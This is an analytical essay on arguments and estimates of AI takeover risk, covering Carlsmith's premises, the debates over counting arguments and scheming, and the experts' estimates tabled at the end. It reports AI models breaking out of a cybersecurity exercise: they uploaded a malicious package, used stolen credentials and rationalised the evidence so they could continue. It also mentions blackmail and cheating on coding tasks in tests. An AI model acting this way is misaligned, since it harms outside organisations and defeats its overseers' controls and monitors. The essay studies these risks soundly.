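Some researchers hold that only a proof is enough when an adversary is looking for flaws. Suppose one input in a billion makes a system fail. A million random tests would have a 99.9% chance of all passing, but an attacker who searches cleverly needs to find only one bad input. A highly capable AI system trying to escape control would be such an attacker, searching for flaws in its own safeguards. ARC's heuristic estimators are an attempt to measure failures as rare as the one in this example without a proof.

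Others point out that people often have good reason to be confident without a proof, as airline passengers do when they expect to land safely. In several dangerous industries, engineers have to write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For an AI model, the main claim might be that it won't enable an amateur to make a nerve agent. The smaller claims might be that the model lacks some of the necessary knowledge, that filters block most dangerous requests and that expert testers failed to get round them.

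A safety case is usually a heuristic argument in this report's sense, even if some of its evidence is mathematical proof. If somebody finds a new way to phrase requests that gets past the filters, the conclusion may be false even though every test result in the case is still true. Safety cases can also overlook existing dangers. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that its safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

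The two sides disagree more about whether the AI system will be an adversary than about security. Someone can accept that only a proof would hold against a brilliant attacker and still think that developers can become confident in other ways that a system won't become one, for instance by watching for early signs of deception during training. The other side replies that a system could behave well at every level of ability tested so far and badly at the next. Experience with aircraft doesn't settle this, because an AI system might deliberately behave well to pass a test, which an aircraft can't do.

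Even against an adversary, a proof guarantees only what its premises cover. An attacker who can't break seL4's code may be able to learn secrets by timing it. Cryptographers manage this problem by making many systems depend on a few assumptions that everybody tries to break. An unproved assumption can be good enough. Most mathematicians would probably be willing to run the Goldbach program on their own computers, although nobody has proved that it is safe.

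How much certainty is enough depends on the stakes. Suppose that a successful deployment would bring 1 unit of benefit and a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm. Deployment is worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe is below about 0.1%. A rough argument that puts the chance at 5% is therefore a good reason to wait, even if it has obvious gaps, but an equally rough argument that the system is 95% likely to be safe is not a good reason to deploy it.

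This asymmetry has limits. Waiting has downsides too, and if a system would save many lives, the threshold should be higher. Stories about catastrophe are also easy to invent, so an argument for caution has to make the danger at least somewhat credible. The threshold applies to proofs as well. As in Ord and colleagues' calculation, if there is a 1% chance that the world model is badly wrong, and a 20% chance of catastrophe in that case, the risk is 0.2%, which is still too high.

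## The case for AI takeover as a chain of uncertain premises

A rough argument that puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% can be reason enough not to deploy an AI system. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, reached about that figure for AI development as a whole. He split the argument into six premises and multiplied their probabilities, and he published the separate numbers so that people who disagreed could say where.

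### Six premises and a product

All six premises are about the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true.

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking. (65%)
2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems. (80%)
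3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to deploy. (40%)
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do, say, more than $1 trillion of damage. (65%)
5. Some of this power-seeking will go so far that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power. (40%)
6. That will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. (95%)

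The product is 5.1%. In a note added in May 2022, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%.

If all six premises are true, the catastrophe happens, so the argument is valid. The multiplication is deductive too, because the probability that all six premises are true is exactly the product of these conditional probabilities. But a takeover could also happen if one of the premises is false. For example, somebody might build such systems out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. The product is therefore a lower limit, and Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

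Nearly all the doubt is about the premises, as with Scott's version of Gödel's argument for God. But Carlsmith's premises are predictions, and his reasons for them are heuristic. He puts the probability of strong incentives at 80% because planning seems useful for many of the jobs people want AI to do. The other 20% is mostly due to the possibility that collections of specialised programs will do those jobs instead.

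Modest changes to the probabilities of the premises change the overall probability a lot. The table shows the effect of moving the first five by ten percentage points, and of treating the first two as certain while leaving the rest unchanged.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Ten points lower | Ten points higher | First two certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Capable systems | 65% | 55% | 75% | 100% |
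| 2. Incentives | 80% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 4. Serious damage | 65% | 55% | 75% | 65% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Total | 5% | 2% | 12% | 10% |

Carlsmith's own low and high estimates gave overall probabilities from about 1% to about 40%. He also wrote that his best guess varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

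### Do many stages make a claim look too unlikely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky had attacked this style of estimate five years earlier, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016). His example was a forecast by Nate Silver, who listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, for an overall chance of 1 in 64. Once Trump had done the first four, the same method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

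Yudkowsky mainly complains that people forget to update on the earlier stages when they estimate a later one. They should imagine a world where all the earlier stages have happened and ask what else is probably true there. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, premises 3 and 5 each have a 70% chance of being true. If it is easy, each has a 10% chance. Each premise therefore has a 40% chance overall, which is the figure Carlsmith gave. But if premise 3 turns out to be true, AI is probably hard to control, and the chance of premise 5 rises to 62.5%. Using that figure raises Carlsmith's total from 5% to 8%. He intended his numbers to be conditional in this way and warned readers about the bias, so it isn't clear that he made the mistake.

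People also avoid very high probabilities because they sound overconfident. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that anyone who avoids them can make any claim look unlikely by adding stages. Twenty stages at 90% each multiply to about 12%. *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* ends by advising against reasoning this way at all.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises a different objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He agrees that the risk is at least 5% but thinks it is much higher. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Carlsmith requires all six of his conditions to hold, whereas Soares thinks any one of several conditions could be enough for catastrophe. If five independent dangers each have a 20% chance of destroying us, the total risk is 67%.

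This can mislead just as badly in the other direction, because anyone reluctant to give a danger less than 20% can reach a high total by listing more dangers. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that a claim can't be more probable than the least probable thing it requires. "AI will take over" depends on every step needed to get there, even when it is stated as a single claim. Carlsmith makes a similar point about short arguments. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. He didn't consider this much of a check, because he was already used to thinking in terms of his six premises.

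Both sides describe mistakes that people make, and neither mistake is in the multiplication. It seems more useful to ask of each premise whether the catastrophe could happen without it. It could happen without premise 3, because a careless developer could still deploy a dangerous system even if safe ones turn out to be about as easy to build. Carlsmith's figures imply a 31% chance that people can build such systems, have strong incentives to do so and don't find safe ones much harder to build. If one in twenty of those cases ended in catastrophe, the total would rise by about 1.6 percentage points, which is roughly what he allowed for.

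### Near-certainty without a calculation

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and the title states its conclusion. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book never clearly sets out its premises. Judging by the passages they quote, the main steps are these:

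1. Training doesn't reliably give an AI system the goals its developers want. The main support is an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for having descendants and produced creatures that love ice cream. An online appendix adds six examples from real systems, including blackmail in a test and cheating on coding tasks.
2. Most of the goals it might have instead would be fatal to us if it pursued them hard enough. The support is a conceptual argument about the range of possible goals.
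3. A superintelligent system could kill everyone, and would do so as a side effect of pursuing its goals. The support is reasoning about what such an agent could do, with a long story about a fictional AI called Sable.
4. Developers won't be able to learn from their mistakes. They can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods then have to work first time on one that isn't. This is also a conceptual argument.

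If all four steps are correct, the conclusion more or less follows. The book's argument is thus similar in form to Carlsmith's, but it needs much higher probabilities. To be 95% sure of all four steps, one would need to be nearly 99% sure of each, given the ones before it. An analogy with evolution can make the first step plausible, but it is hard to see how it could make anyone that sure.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, dispute the analogy between training and evolution. Evolution selects genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every number in a neural network, so they think it is more like bringing up a child. If everyone around a child thinks that lending money at interest is wrong, the child will probably think so too. This is a good reply, but their own analogy also has a gap, because a child starts with a human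 brain.

They also argue that the six examples show human failings rather than alien ones, and that such behaviour is rare. One reader replied that an AI system needn't be alien to be dangerous, since a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. That seems right, so step 1 can hold without the word "alien".

On step 4, Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but not in others. They suggest Microsoft is in roughly that position today, because nobody can simply switch it off but it can't conquer the world. Developers could find and fix problems during that period, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares answer by analogy that enslaved dragons will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows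 whether growing slowly would make them safer.

### Can anyone test the argument?

Barnett and colleagues' most serious charge is that no observation would count against the theory. If an AI system is friendly, Yudkowsky and Soares can say that training taught it to sound friendly. By that reasoning, we should take seriously the possibility that a coworker's homemade cookies are poisoned. Barnett and colleagues argue that poisoning isn't plausible without specific evidence of a plot.

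In the discussion below the essay, defenders of the book replied that some dangers appear only in very capable systems, and that a logical argument can be a good reason for concern before such systems exist. They are right about logical arguments. Euclid's proof about primes, for example, needs no experiment to support it. But an argument that rests on disputed premises about how training works needs evidence for those premises.

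The charge is also somewhat overstated. Barnett and colleagues count the millions of harmless conversations people have with AI systems every day as evidence against the theory, which they couldn't do if it were completely untestable. But this evidence is weak, because a system with hostile goals has little to gain from revealing them while people can still shut it down. Suppose the pessimistic theory gives a 90% chance that we would rarely catch today's systems plotting, and the optimistic theory gives 99%. Rarely catching them then favours the optimistic theory by only 1.1 to 1.

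### Counting the goals a system might have

The second step of the book's argument depends on how many dangerous goals there are. The best-known argument of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023). A schemer is an AI system that behaves well in training so that it can pursue other goals later. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, but a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well serves all of them for now. So there are "more" possible schemers, and other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one. Carlsmith prefers a looser version, that training could produce a schemer in many ways and so the possibility deserves serious weight.

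Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers, using 992 of the 100 million possible sums as examples. The number of functions that get those 992 right has more than 430 million digits, and almost all of them give wrong answers nearly everywhere else. By that logic, the network should have learned one of those functions, but it learned to add.

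Bad networks exist, but ordinary training doesn't tend to produce them. Other researchers deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones.

Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. Suppose a system could have any of ten goals, one helpful and nine that lead to scheming. The chance of scheming is 90% if we count goals, but 50% if we count types of system, schemers and non-schemers. Both calculations are correct, but neither accounts for how training works.

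*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is chosen at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

- If we choose the two ends of the chord at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If we choose a random radius and then a random point on it as the chord's midpoint, the answer is 1/2.
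- If we choose the midpoint at random from the whole area inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each answer has a short, correct proof. The answers differ because "a random chord" has no definite meaning until someone says how the chord is chosen. "A random goal" has the same problem, and so do the equally weighted permutations in the power-seeking theorems.

Defenders of counting arguments have two good replies. The first is that Belrose and Pope counted functions when they should have counted settings of a network's internal numbers. Far more settings produce simple rules like addition than produce messy ones. If we count settings, we should expect networks to learn to add, and the argument about goals may still hold.

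The second reply, from Steven Byrnes, is that a schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its goal, so we can't infer a system's goal from its success in training. In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to fetch a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level learned to run to the right instead. Moving the coin in a few percent of the training levels fixed this. But a schemer would have fetched the coin wherever it was, so moving the coin wouldn't have removed the scheming. Byrnes adds that current systems may not be capable of this kind of scheming.

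Some people think friendly goals are a tiny minority on any reasonable way of counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety* answers this in its comments with an example from evolution. Hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce something as clever as a mouse would produce something with legs, yet evolution produced plenty of clever animals with legs. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that favours "don't kill us" as strongly as evolution favoured legs. *Counting arguments in AI safety* also accepts that counting arguments are some evidence, though weaker the further they are from how training really works.

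Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges on its own at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their main objection can't justify that estimate, because refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it but doesn't show that it is rare. They also offer some separate evidence about what networks tend to learn, but only briefly.

### Models that broke into real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises that required them to find a hidden piece of text. They had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected.

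Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It registered an account with a disposable email address and uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and one of them leaked login details that the model used to get into a security company's database.

In July Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it no longer accepted this explanation. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, and it generally carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, given the same evidence without the earlier context, were much more likely to judge that it came from a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in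 whatever way let it continue.

These incidents support Carlsmith's first two premises. Companies are building systems that can plan and carry out attacks over many hours, and AI systems have also proved some of the hardest theorems in mathematics. It is less clear how well these systems understand what power would do for them.

The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal behaviour this serious, so a system can look fit to deploy when it isn't. But in a simulated version of the incident, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Barnett and colleagues expect this sort of gradual improvement, although Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts the models' real behaviour.

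The later premises have much less support. The damage was far below $1 trillion, and Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they had done. The models did collect passwords and access as a means to an end, as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, but people had given them that end. More worryingly, a monitor that reads the models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real. Other monitors would have caught the incident.

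Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only these four incidents this severe. We can't treat that as a failure rate, because most of those runs gave the models no chance to attack a real system. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, though the independent research group METR has begun an investigation.

### Estimates for one, three and ten years

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on heuristic arguments and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, used to expect AI to develop fairly gradually and safely. In September 2026, he warned of a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term (Semafor, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026). In November, he put the chance of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible (Wells, *Driverless*,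 2026). A few days later, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than 1% (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. But he described the risk from existing models as "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026).

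| | Event | Period | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | The same | By 2070 | More than 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover | One year | About 10% |
| Christiano, 2026 | AI takeover, if development goes at full speed | Three years | About 50% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |

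Christiano and Hubinger may disagree less than it seems from their numbers. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean a situation in which AI systems are in charge and people can't stop them. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, which is not the same as everyone dying. If the chance of takeover were 50% and a quarter of takeovers killed everyone, the chance of extinction would be 12.5%, which fits Hubinger's estimate.

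The gap between Christiano and Carlsmith's 2021 figures is harder to explain away. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano changed his mind partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. These results are evidence about how capable AI is, so they bear mainly on premise 1. But even if the first two premises are certain, Carlsmith's other figures give only 10%. To reach 50%, the remaining four would have to average about 84%. So Christiano must also be much more pessimistic about controlling such systems. He thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working on a superintelligence.

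None of these revisions came from finding an invalid step, as Heawood did in Kempe's proof. Carlsmith's total doubled although his argument was as valid as before. Readers therefore learn very little about how worried to be from knowing that the argument is valid. Well-informed people who have read the same arguments about AI still disagree about the probabilities by a factor of ten or more.

Estimates that agree may still all be wrong in the same way, just as proof checkers who share a blind spot can all miss the same error. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10% risk of extinction "not unreasonable", which is close to Hubinger's figure. But people in this field read each other's work, and Carlsmith admitted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

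This dispute, unlike most in philosophy, is about predictions, so events should eventually settle it. Carlsmith chose 2070 partly because he expected many of his readers, or their children, to live to see the outcome.
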